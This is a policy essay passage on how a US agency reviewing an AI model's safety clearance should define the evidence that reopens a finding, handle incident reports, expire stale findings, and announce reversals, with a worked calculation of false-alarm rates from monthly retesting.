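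### Writing the conditions for reopening

In his June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

A clause like this allows the secretary to change a finding but never requires him to. If researchers found a serious jailbreak, he could leave the finding unchanged without breaking any promise. If Anthropic criticized the administration, he could call that a change of circumstances. An agency can instead list the evidence that would require it to act.

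| Evidence | Who has to report it | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable way around the safeguards, for a risk the finding covers | Developer, within days; outside researchers may | Tests it on this model and comparable ones by a fixed date |
| More successful attacks in a retest than the standard allows | CAISI | Repeats the test and reopens the finding if the result holds |
| Serious harm in which the model played a part | Developer; victims and other companies may | Considers temporary limits at once, then investigates |
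| A stolen account or leak at a trusted partner | The partner and the developer | Suspends that partner's access and checks whether others share the weakness |
| A new model version or a weaker filter | Developer, before release | Decides whether the old finding still applies |
| An error or omission in the original tests | Any tester, or the developer | Has outside reviewers examine it |

The list can't cover everything, so the secretary should still be able to reopen a finding for another reason if he publishes it.

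**Incident reports.** Anthropic promised in June to report malicious activity to the government, but Boeing's failure to share a simulator result shows that a duty to report attacks is too narrow. Developers should also have to hand over internal test results that contradict the evidence for a finding, including results from before the agency issued it. Companies have reasons to withhold bad news, so the agency also needs its own sources, as Britain had in the Edinburgh unit. Outside researchers should be able to report to the agency directly, with legal protection for good-faith testing.

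The 1989 opinion on BSE was provisional, but ministers were still relying on it years later. Every finding should state when its evidence goes out of date, perhaps after six months, and the agency should publish a fresh test by then. If the agency misses the date, a block should lapse and a clearance should stay in force, as proposed earlier, but the agency's website should mark the clearance as out of date so users know it hasn't been checked recently.

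**Who can trigger a review.** The FAA's crash estimate went to a review board in Seattle, and the House committee could not establish which senior officials in Washington knew of it. A warning from CAISI's testers should go to a named official, who must sign a decision to continue or stop within a few days. The outside review panel, the developer and allied governments' testing bodies should also be able to demand a written answer. Anyone else can submit evidence, but the agency should be free to dismiss weak claims briefly, because rivals could otherwise overwhelm it with complaints about each other.

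### Announcing a reversal

When the agency reverses a finding, it should publish what it got wrong, when it first had evidence of the error, and what users should do now. It should also list any other findings that relied on the same test. The agency should announce the reversal as prominently as the original finding and notify business customers directly, because posting it online isn't enough. Only about one in ten respondents to the New York survey knew of the EPA website that carried its air data.

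The agency should also explain in its announcement whether it made a mistake or circumstances changed. If attackers invented a technique in September, a finding from July may have been reasonable when officials made it. If testers overlooked a known technique, the agency should admit that and explain how it will test for it in future. If officials changed the standard, they should apply the new one to every comparable model.

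Frequent reversals can make even honest officials look arbitrary, and chance alone can produce them. Suppose the standard allows 1% of attacks to succeed, and CAISI retests a model every month with 300 attacks. It expects three successes if the model is exactly at the limit, so it reopens the finding at seven or more. Such a model would reach seven by luck in about 3.3% of tests. Over a year of monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

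1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 33%.

If CAISI has to get the same result in an immediate second test before officials act, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about 1%. The second test would also slow the response to real problems. A model whose true failure rate had risen to 3% would fail a single test about 80% of the time, but both tests in a given month only about 64% of the time. The chance of catching it within two months is about 87%.

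A month's delay is too long if attackers are already using a weakness, so officials should act on a confirmed attack without the second test. They can first limit the affected function or group of users, which is easier to reverse than taking the whole model off the market. Officials will sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be safe. If they announced the trigger beforehand, published the evidence and lifted the limit on the date they had set, the public can at least check that they followed their own rule.
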